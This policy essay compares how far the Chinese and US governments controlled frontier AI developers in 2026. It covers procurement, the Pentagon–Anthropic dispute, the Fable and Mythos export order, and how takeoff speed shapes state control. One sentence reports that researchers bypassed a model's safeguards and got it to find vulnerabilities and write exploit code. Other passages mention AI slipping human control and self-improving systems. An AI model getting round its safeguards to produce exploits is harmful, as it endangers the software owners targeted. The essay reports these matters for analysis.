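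The plan also promises companies more freedom. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents, writes in the same forum that "leading enterprises" on state-funded projects are to get more say over their technical methods, partners and spending. Officials also want companies to take a larger part in national decisions about technology. According to Murphy, this is because too many Chinese breakthroughs happen in state universities and institutes, where nobody turns them into products. The government would have little reason to make these promises if it planned to dictate research to private developers.

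### Procurement and rival cities

Officials have more influence when they are buyers. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes a finance ministry proposal to discount the price of domestic products by 20% when officials compare bids. A Chinese bid of 12 million yuan would then count as 9.6 million and beat a foreign bid of 10 million. Sun also says that Zhipu adapted its GLM models to Huawei and Cambricon chips partly because large public contracts had come to require this in practice, although American sanctions gave Zhipu another strong reason to do so.

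In Sun's view, the state makes following its priorities the cheapest option for firms rather than directing them to build particular models. Procurement can therefore influence which chips a model runs on and which products a company builds around it. It has less influence over frontier research, because a hospital or city office usually buys a finished service and doesn't care how the developer plans to train the next model.

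City and provincial governments add their own rewards, usually for applications. Matthew Johnson's article for the Jamestown Foundation, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, describes several schemes. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" contest that drew more than 120 companies. Days later, Anhui province held one with over 300 project teams, and some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up there. In April 2025 Shanghai started a programme covering fields including robots, scientific AI and brain-inspired systems.

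This rivalry can be wasteful. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told the DigiChina forum that local officials' efforts to meet their targets had helped cause the glut of data centres. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. The competition is useful to a sought-after developer, because if one city attaches unwelcome conditions to its money, another may offer better ones.

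### What police purchases did for face recognition

The best measurement of how state buying affects Chinese AI companies comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023), a study of an older technology, face recognition. The study used nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, records of 9,267 episodes of unrest and data on the software companies produced.

"AI-tocracy" found that local authorities in China bought more face recognition after local unrest, and that the purchases seemed to reduce later unrest. The companies that won contracts then produced about 49% more software in the following two years than they had before, some of it for commercial customers. They also became more likely to export. The paper found no detectable harm to AI companies that didn't win contracts.

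Companies that win contracts may already be growing quickly, which would make the contracts look more useful than they were. The study dealt with this partly by looking at contracts that followed local unrest, which a company's own growth is unlikely to have caused. The result is fairly convincing for face recognition.

The benefit that face-recognition companies get from police contracts probably doesn't carry over well to frontier models. Police forces own enormous amounts of camera footage, which a contractor can use to improve software that it also sells to shops or banks. Language models learn mainly from text, code and practice on tasks, and the police have no comparable store of those. The police were also a major customer for face recognition, whereas Alibaba and ByteDance have huge private markets. Most importantly, frontier developers are short of advanced chips, which government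 contracts don't supply.

The study also counted software products, so its finding of 49% more doesn't measure the quality of the technology. State purchases may still matter a good deal to a developer like Zhipu, which has many government customers.

### The state's own laboratories

The government can pay its own laboratories to do research that companies won't. The best-known one devoted to AGI is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, or BIGAI. Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed its creation in 2020, with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. Its director, Zhu Songchun, previously worked at the University of California, Los Angeles. In Zhu's approach, "small data, big tasks", AI learns by acting in a real or simulated environment, much as a child does, instead of training on a large part of the internet.

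*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two related institutes in Wuhan. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the first, Wuhan AI Research, which planned to employ 200 researchers and helped develop Zidong Taichu, a model that handles text, images and other data. The second, under Peking University, has Zhu as its chief scientist. It is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of artificial people on which officials could test policies. Zhu has said that the simulator could also monitor population flows in large cities.

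Hannas and colleagues think these projects could lead to an AGI that learns from a whole city and has the Party's values built in. They expect the government to extend the system to other cities if it works in Wuhan. Their sources are mostly announcements by the institutes and local officials, which are better evidence of ambition than of results.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the state's leading AI laboratories, works on the same kind of large models as the companies and has published a series called Intern. In July 2025 it released Intern-S1, a model for scientific work. It built the language part by further training Qwen3, a model from the private company Alibaba.

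The available figures suggest a large gap in computing power. The Wuhan AI Computing Center, which hosts Zidong Taichu, had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, and some 300 companies were using it. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual for such centres, it equals roughly 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. ByteDance's site in Malaysia alone has the equivalent of about 90,000. Even the 30,000 petaflops that officials projected for the whole of Wuhan in 2025 would be a third of that site's capacity.

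Zidong Taichu's third version had a claimed 100 billion parameters in late 2024, when DeepSeek released V3 with 671 billion. Parameter counts are a crude guide to ability, and the state laboratories may have access to other computing centres. But the Chinese models near the top of international rankings in 2026 came from companies. The state laboratories would matter much more if Zhu were right that large language models are the wrong route to AGI, but recent progress gives little support to that view.

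### "General AI" or AGI?

Johnson makes the fullest case that the leadership itself wants AGI. He argues that the Party is pursuing both breakthroughs in general models and the spread of AI through the economy, and that each goal supports the other. In his account, AGI was already on the research agenda in 2017, local governments began working towards it in 2020, and DeepSeek's R1 convinced the leadership in early 2025 that AGI was within reach.

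Kyle Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, covers much of the same material and finds hardly anything about AGI in it. He thinks officials see AI as a powerful general technology, like electricity or the internet, and care most about using it widely. In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", and judged the Skeptic's case stronger.

Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI in the American sense or "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The main documents can be read either way.

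| Document | Evidence for an AGI goal | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI plan, 2017 | Lists theories of general AI as a research topic | Mentions them once, in passing |
| Xi's Politburo speech, 2018 | Urges scientists to explore AI's "uncharted zones" | Doesn't use the term |
| Politburo meeting, 2023 | Calls for the development of general AI | A Party newspaper later contrasted this with AI for single tasks |
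| AI+ plan, 2025 | Promotes agents and general models across society | Doesn't mention AGI and sets targets for adoption |
| Five-Year Plan, 2026 | Encourages work on paths towards general AI | Gives it one phrase, and the government's work report for the year omits it |

Chan and ChinaTalk both rely on the 2023 newspaper article, but it supports them less than they suggest. In Chan's translation, the article equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes a system that draws inferences like a human and solves unfamiliar problems creatively. That is close to what American developers mean by AGI. ChinaTalk also mentions that the article described the technology as still in its early stages, which is a better point for the sceptics.

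A different weakness in Johnson's reading is that he often treats support for large models or AI agents as support for AGI, though a government might want both simply to make its factories more productive. Even an official "AGI" programme can be modest. ChinaTalk describes a funding round in which the industry ministry included AGI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects were to build data centres with just 1,024 chips.

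The 15th Five-Year Plan can be read as evidence for or against a national project to build AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called it the first important national policy document to mention AGI, while the Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found its tone on AI "remarkably subdued". The plan also calls for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters, which would be necessary both for a serious attempt at AGI and for serving a billion users.

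### Checking both sides against 2026

In February 2026 Chan named three changes that would suggest Beijing was racing towards AGI: importing as many Nvidia H200 chips as possible, starting to centralise computing power, and moving away from open models to protect its advantage. None of these had happened by December. Officials left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, Alibaba and Tencent still ran their own data centres, and the export rules drafted in October offered automatic licences for new open models.

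The decision about the chips is the most informative, because officials put Chinese chipmakers ahead of faster AI progress. This suggests that AGI isn't their top priority. They may still want it in the long term, since a government that expected AGI in 15 years might accept slower progress now to build a chip industry that Washington couldn't cut off.

Official language has changed more than policy. In July, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xi made his first known public remarks about the risk of losing control of AI. In November an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflicted with people's and threatened human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such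 an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown and may express only the journal's view.

Other recent reporting still points to adoption as the priority. In September, VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) described officials as intensely focused on domestic uses of AI that they could monitor and steer. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

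ChinaTalk said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began to centralise resources radically and changed their tone. The tone has begun to change, but there is little sign of such centralisation. The evidence so far supports Chan and ChinaTalk's view that there is no state-led race, as well as Johnson's view that the leadership hasn't dismissed AGI. The *Qiushi* article suggests that some people near the top of the Party now take AGI more seriously.

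### What the founders want

Company founders are much more open about wanting AGI than officials are. In May 2026, at an online meeting with prospective investors, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said repeatedly that he was committed to AGI. A source told Jiang that Liang said DeepSeek works on anything that would make its models more intelligent and has no interest in anything else.

That was a bold thing to tell investors while the government was promoting AI in factories and hospitals. State investors still joined the June round and put in far more in October. Officials may have decided that DeepSeek's open models would spread through the economy whatever Liang's priorities were. There is no report of a state investor asking him to change those priorities.

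Other companies have similar aims. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin chose the company's name because he saw AGI as a "moonshot". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a talk in 2025 about going beyond AGI to systems that surpass people and improve themselves. In July 2026 Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, announced a "Touch High" plan for AGI research in a letter to employees, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports. Baidu's Robin Li has been more doubtful and has said that today's best AI is far from AGI.

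The order of events doesn't fit very well with Johnson's view that ambitions like Alibaba's are a response to national directives. Liang said "our destination is AGI" in a 2024 interview, two years before the Five-Year Plan mentioned exploring it, and Wu's talk went well beyond anything in the AI+ plan published a month earlier. If either side followed the other, it was probably the government, which became more interested in frontier models after DeepSeek had built one.

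The state has had more success influencing how developers pursue their goals than setting them. For instance, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips, and it tried. But Liang seems to have kept control over what DeepSeek builds.

### The merger that AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known forecast, had China starting a national project by now. In its detailed scenario of how AI might develop, an invented company, DeepCent, stands in for China's leading developer. In mid-2026 the country's leader decides that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI and begins to nationalise AI research.

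The first step in the scenario is a system for companies to share what they know. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model parameters and dividing tasks between their data centres. Over about a year, the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent, and many eventually move to a secure zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The collective uses almost half of China's AI computing power. The merger therefore finishes in 2027, but should be well under way by December 2026.

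There is no publicly known national project to build general AI. The companies compete for money and customers, and investors value them separately. In June 2026 Zhipu was worth about $95 billion, DeepSeek $59 billion, Moonshot $30 billion and MiniMax $18 billion. DeepSeek raised more money in October.

An early agreement to exchange research could stay secret, but the later stages would be very hard to hide. By ChinaTalk's figures, half of China's computing power is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and only some 1.8 million are inside the country. A collective that used half of China's computing power but kept to domestic data centres would need almost four-fifths of the capacity there, which Alibaba's cloud customers would notice.

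Kokotajlo and colleagues were more accurate about China's technical position. They expected it to have about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and to be around six months behind the best American models. Epoch AI estimates China's share at about 10%, and six months is close to the gap that most measurements found that summer. The scenario was wrong, at least on timing, to assume that Chinese leaders would respond to being behind by taking over the companies.

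They may also just be late. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, estimated that measurable AI progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had forecast, and they later raised this to 75%. The scenario had the leadership changing its mind in mid-2026, 15 months after publication. At 65% to 75% of the forecast pace, AI would take 20 to 23 months to reach the same point, so the change would come between December 2026 and March 2027. This assumes that Chinese politics keeps up with AI progress, and the decision to leave the H200s in Hong Kong suggests that it may not.

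## Is China's starting position more state-led than America's?

China's AI developers are under more state control than America's, but at the end of 2026 the difference was smaller than it first appears. Chinese officials have standing powers over what developers offer the public and which chips they import, while the US government has few routine powers of this kind. Yet in 2026 the US government acted more abruptly against one developer, Anthropic, than the Chinese government is publicly known to have acted against any Chinese developer since the crackdown of 2020–2022. Anthropic objected publicly and sued the government, and no Chinese frontier developer is known to have sued the Chinese government.

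### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account of the dispute over those limits is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. The limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used its model. The Defense Department was not concerned about them at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

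That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop the whole government from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

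Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. His department still kept negotiating with Anthropic and told it "we are very close here".

Lin ruled against the government on 27 August, six months after the ban. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. Their only justification for the three measures was a four-page memo, written after two of them had been taken. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

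The label stayed in force because the department had issued a second one under a different law, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second label by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the case was still going on in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three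 major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. That is a good reason to switch suppliers, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes aircraft parts should be forbidden to use Claude in its accounts department.

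### A voluntary channel

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

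Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) calls the June text a scaled-back version, but *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes it as nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May, so the delay may have changed little.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the order sets up a good deal of official machinery even though participation is voluntary. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives believed within weeks that the government expected early access whether or not the law required it. A developer that wants government contracts or hopes to avoid an export ban has a strong reason to volunteer.

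### The order on Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed that order, his administration forced a model off the market by other means. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to selected partners for defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

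On 12 June Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

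The company complied but said publicly that the government was wrong. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every older model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, though, the order kept foreigners from doing something they could already do with a Chinese model.

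The government eased its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for "certain trusted partners", as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the export controls on both Mythos and Fable, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter. A week later, Mythos was still available only to approved American organisations.

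Before the controls ended, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and to work with officials on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls if the company didn't (Cyber Security News, 2026). Anthropic also promised to lend staff to government testers and give them significant computing power. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers after only a request from the government (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

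Chinese developers face a slower but more predictable system. Officials test a chatbot before its launch, and companies can prepare using a published standard. Washington acted three days after launch, without such a standard. Unlike Washington's order, China's draft export controls of October would let foreigners keep using restricted Chinese models online.

### Talk of public shares

OpenAI held early talks in the summer about giving the US government 5% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea with Trump in 2025, and Anthropic reportedly took no part in the discussions (TechSpot). Trump said a public stake in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing". People in the industry have suggested stakes of 1% to 5%, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax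 paid in shares (Axios, *Trump*, 2026).

The idea is less unusual than it would have been a few years ago. The US government already owns shares in chipmakers, including Intel, and in mining and quantum computing companies, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

How much control a stake would bring depends on its terms. Shares in a public wealth fund that paid money to citizens might give officials no say. The Miami Herald's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* describes another option, putting government representatives on company boards, which would be much closer to a Chinese golden share. In Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Mallaby raises the possibility that Altman is simply trying to make friends in government. If so, his approach seems much like the proactive alignment that Nye and Sun describe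 in China. Chinese state investors, by contrast, had to pay for their shares in DeepSeek.

The US government is not publicly known to hold a stake in any leading American developer. A columnist at Semafor doubts that it ever will, but suggests that Trump could use export controls like June's to pressure the companies.

### What the companies still decide

Anthropic made one of the year's most important decisions about frontier AI without visible state involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company may, however, have hoped that restraint would make regulators trust it more.

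Trump has not asked for general powers over the developers. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His administration has relied on contracts, export law and personal pressure, which let it act quickly against one company without writing rules for all of them. OpenAI and Google cannot easily predict from Anthropic's experience what would get one of their own models banned.

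### The six decisions side by side

The table shows the strongest degree of control that each government is publicly known to have used on a frontier developer since the start of 2025, or that it applies as a routine requirement.

| Decision | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and votes | **Inducement:** state investors supplied 27% of the money in DeepSeek's October round | **None known:** OpenAI has discussed giving up 5% |
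| Release of models | **Veto:** public chatbots need approval before launch | **Command, in effect:** Anthropic withdrew two models after the June order |
| Access to compute | **Veto:** officials left about 600,000 Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong | **None known:** developers buy the chips they can afford |
| Departure of people and technology | **Veto:** officials limit foreign travel by AI staff | **Veto, for 18 days:** the June order barred foreigners from two models |
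| Military use | **None established:** the army can use published models without asking | **Inducement and attempted command:** a contract worth up to $200 million, then a threat to compel |
| Research goals | **Inducement:** grants and state purchases favour official priorities | **Inducement:** Anthropic promised teams for shared government priorities |

Adding up the cells would misleadingly suggest that the two countries are about equal. China's veto over releases covers every new public chatbot, while the American entry in the same row rests on a single order to Anthropic. The American entry ranks higher because that order led to the removal of models already on sale, although it did not formally require Anthropic to cut off Americans.

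The two entries for departures also cover different kinds of restriction. American officials briefly restricted who could use a model, while Chinese officials have spent nearly two years restricting where engineers can go.

The United States most clearly scores higher than China in the military use row. American developers work openly with the armed forces under contracts, so they can dispute the terms or refuse the work. The Chinese army can download a DeepSeek model without asking the company, so it may never learn whether the company would have refused. Chinese law gives the state a stronger claim on a developer's help, so China would probably score higher if the row measured legal power instead of known use.

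Hegseth also never carried out his threat to compel Anthropic. He told the company that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns. A government with several willing suppliers has less need to command any one of them.

State control in China exceeds that in America most in compute, which is probably also where the difference matters most. Washington has a great deal of power over which chips Chinese companies can buy, but it has not rationed chips among American developers.

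### A strong baseline or a new one?

The Cairo Review argues that Chinese officials had strong supervision in place from the start, whereas Washington is having to build it in a hurry. On this view, the main danger in China is that the state will gradually steer companies too much, driving away talent and discouraging experiments, while the main danger in America is that companies will keep too much freedom until a crisis forces the government into a rushed and legally improvised intervention. The June order fits this description of American intervention well.

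The essay also predicts that Washington will tighten control in three stages. Officials would first get to see what developers are doing, then attach conditions to releases, and finally draw the companies into military and intelligence work. Events haven't followed that order. Intelligence agencies were using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA by June 2026, but developers still have no general federal duty to show officials a new model. President Biden's 2023 order required them to share safety test results and report large computing clusters, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

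The essay claims more broadly that the United States has already begun *soft nationalization*, in which the government gains authority over companies that stay privately owned. Writers who described the idea in 2024 expected Washington to add controls one at a time as security fears grew, and to take full control of a company only as a last resort. Some of the measures they listed have since appeared.

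| Measure expected in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early government access to new models | A voluntary channel of up to 30 days |
| Government approval of customers | Used for Mythos 5, and for GPT-5.6 by request |
| A government shareholding | Under discussion for OpenAI |
| Government permission for large training runs | Not adopted |
| Limits on researchers' travel | Not adopted in the United States, but in use in China |

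The prediction was fairly accurate about the kinds of control, but less accurate about how they would arise. In it, officials would choose measures to fit the security threat. But a judge found that the harshest measures of 2026 were retaliation for criticism, and the June order ended after 18 days. Control has also fallen as well as risen, since Trump scrapped Biden's reporting rules before creating a weaker channel of his own.

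The term "soft nationalization" is also too broad to be very useful without details. Governments buy and test private companies' products in many industries, and people don't consider an ordinary drug maker nationalized for that reason. The approved list of Mythos customers is stronger evidence of soft nationalization, because officials helped decide who could buy a private company's best product. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn goes further and mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for AI far beyond human ability.

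### Courts, elections and saying no

A table of government actions doesn't show what a company can do in response. Anthropic could ask an independent judge to examine the Pentagon's reasons, and it obtained the emails and memos behind the decision. Alibaba has also challenged the Pentagon in American courts, with some success. A Chinese developer would have to challenge a travel ban or a blocked chip import in courts that the Party directs.

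American courts were still too slow to prevent most of the damage. Anthropic waited six months for its first final ruling and then lost in another court. The June order ended before any judge ruled on it. A government that needs a model withdrawn for only a few weeks can probably achieve that even if its order is unlawful.

American elections can undo controls, as happened with Biden's reporting rules, or bring in a president who wants more of them. China's leaders have also changed course, from the crackdown of 2020 to the friendly symposium of 2025, but neither companies nor the public had a vote on the timing.

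The press and the courts also affect what evidence is available for the table. The American column relies on published orders and on facts that both sides accepted in court. Much of the Chinese column comes from unnamed sources, and some of the most important conversations have probably never leaked. The table is therefore likely to understate Chinese control, particularly over military use.

Anthropic's public refusal was expensive, but the company survived it. In May, three months after Trump's ban, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. It also reportedly turned down requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, before the government used its legal powers. But Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have threatened the company's plans to list its shares. By the end of June, Anthropic was promising officials much closer cooperation.

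## What changes in a gradual takeoff if one state is already in charge?

China's greater authority over its AI developers would help it most in a takeoff that lasted several months. In a takeoff of several years, the US government would have time to gain similar authority, and in one of a few weeks, neither government could take charge before it was over. Even in a takeoff of several months, China's advantage would be limited because its developers have far fewer chips and trail the American frontier by about six months.

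### The argument that China starts ahead

The argument has four premises:

1. A gradual takeoff gives governments time to notice that AI is becoming a source of national power.
2. Governments that notice take important decisions away from companies.
3. That transfer is slow and contested in the United States but largely complete in China.
4. China can therefore mobilise its developers sooner, which pushes America to do the same.

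Several writers support parts of this argument. Writers on soft nationalization in 2024 expected security officials to recognise powerful AI as it developed. An essayist in The Cairo Review thinks governments will insist on control once a model becomes strategically indispensable, and that China begins with stronger supervision. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further, claiming in a joint report with the Select Committee on China that the people who build Chinese models increasingly "answer to Beijing".

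The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also believes America must respond in kind. It has proposed a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) criticise the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* for assuming that rivals would accept being left far behind. They expect China to act to prevent that.

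### Is there still time to notice?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent evidence on the pace of AI progress. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. The group concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion.

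Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

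Doubling the pace would not by itself make the takeoff sudden. Suppose reaching AI far beyond human ability would have taken 36 months at the old pace. It would take about 26 months at 1.4 times that pace, 19 months at 1.9 times and 12 months at three times, so governments would still have at least a year.

They would have much less time if the acceleration fed on itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the effect on researchers may already be much larger than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes as follows:

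- **From overall progress to better algorithms.** Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
- **From better algorithms to research labour.** Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute grows as before, discovering things two to three times as fast takes the square of that in labour, or four to nine times as much.
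- **Harder discoveries.** Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need still more help to keep up the faster pace. That brings her guess to about ten times the labour.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra writes that if better models keep making researchers faster, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

There are good reasons not to treat that extrapolation as a forecast. METR's figures cover benchmark tasks with clear answers, and it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. But METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The takeoff therefore still looks gradual at the end of 2026, though probably less so than a year earlier.

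AI progress is also becoming harder to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The faster trend is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

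Developers themselves may be slow to recognise how capable their models are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Officials outside the company would probably have found out even later.

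Both governments can miss models that companies use only internally. China's approval rules exempt them, and the American voluntary channel covers models that a company is about to release. Internal models can speed up research for months before anyone outside the company uses them. Governments will have time to notice a gradual takeoff only if they inspect the companies' internal work or the companies tell them about it.

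### Does noticing lead to control?

Governments reacted to stronger models in 2026. Washington had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos taken off the market within days of their release, and Beijing drafted export controls on AI. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) had described China's approach as more hands-off than one would expect given the stakes, and suggested that this could change as AI's power became clearer. The approach has since partly changed, especially toward what crosses the border.

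A government can take AI seriously and still leave the main decisions to companies because it thinks they will make faster progress. The US government lifted its restrictions on Fable after 18 days. In July, Xi Jinping spoke publicly about losing control of AI, but China's October draft still offered automatic licences for new open models. Officials who take AI seriously are more likely to intervene, but how they intervene depends on what they fear and what they hope companies will achieve for them.

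The claim that the transfer is "largely complete" in China is the weakest of the four premises. Officials can stop a chatbot launch, a chip import or a researcher's trip abroad, but Liang Wenfeng still seems to decide what DeepSeek tries to build. A more accurate claim is that the Chinese state could take over such decisions with less resistance than the American state would face. This advantage matters more the less time a state has to act.

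### Three takeoffs compared

An example shows how the length of the takeoff changes the result. Suppose China needs 3 months to gain command of its developers and the United States needs 12. Suppose also that both governments notice the takeoff on its first day, decide at once to take charge, and succeed. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| Length of takeoff | China has command | The United States has command | Who decides at the end |
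|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | For the last 33 months | For the last 24 months | Both governments |
| 6 months | For the last 3 months | Never | The Chinese state and American companies |
| 2 months | Never | Never | Companies in both countries |

Of these cases, China's head start changes who is in charge at the end only in the six-month one, though it would do so in any takeoff longer than 3 months and shorter than 12. In the 36-month case, China alone is still in command for nine months. It could use them to build data centres or merge research teams, but they come early, when AI is least powerful, and America then has two years to respond.

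The argument relies on a gradual takeoff to give governments time to notice, but the more gradual the takeoff, the less China's head start in authority over its developers matters. The argument works best if takeoff is slow enough for Beijing to act but too fast for Washington to do so. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which reaches superintelligence in just under a year, would fall in that range.

When each government notices a takeoff could matter as much as its authority. If Beijing recognised a six-month takeoff only in the fourth month, it would gain command after the takeoff had ended. Washington would gain command at the same time as Beijing if it noticed nine months earlier. The fastest progress is happening in American companies, so American officials have a better chance of hearing about it first if they ask.

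Chinese models are also behind American ones. If they stayed six months behind through a six-month takeoff, the best Chinese models at the end would be about as good as the best American ones were at the start. The Chinese state would then control much weaker AI than the American companies did. It might narrow the gap by stealing a model, but it would not close the gap by taking over its own developers, however quickly it acted.

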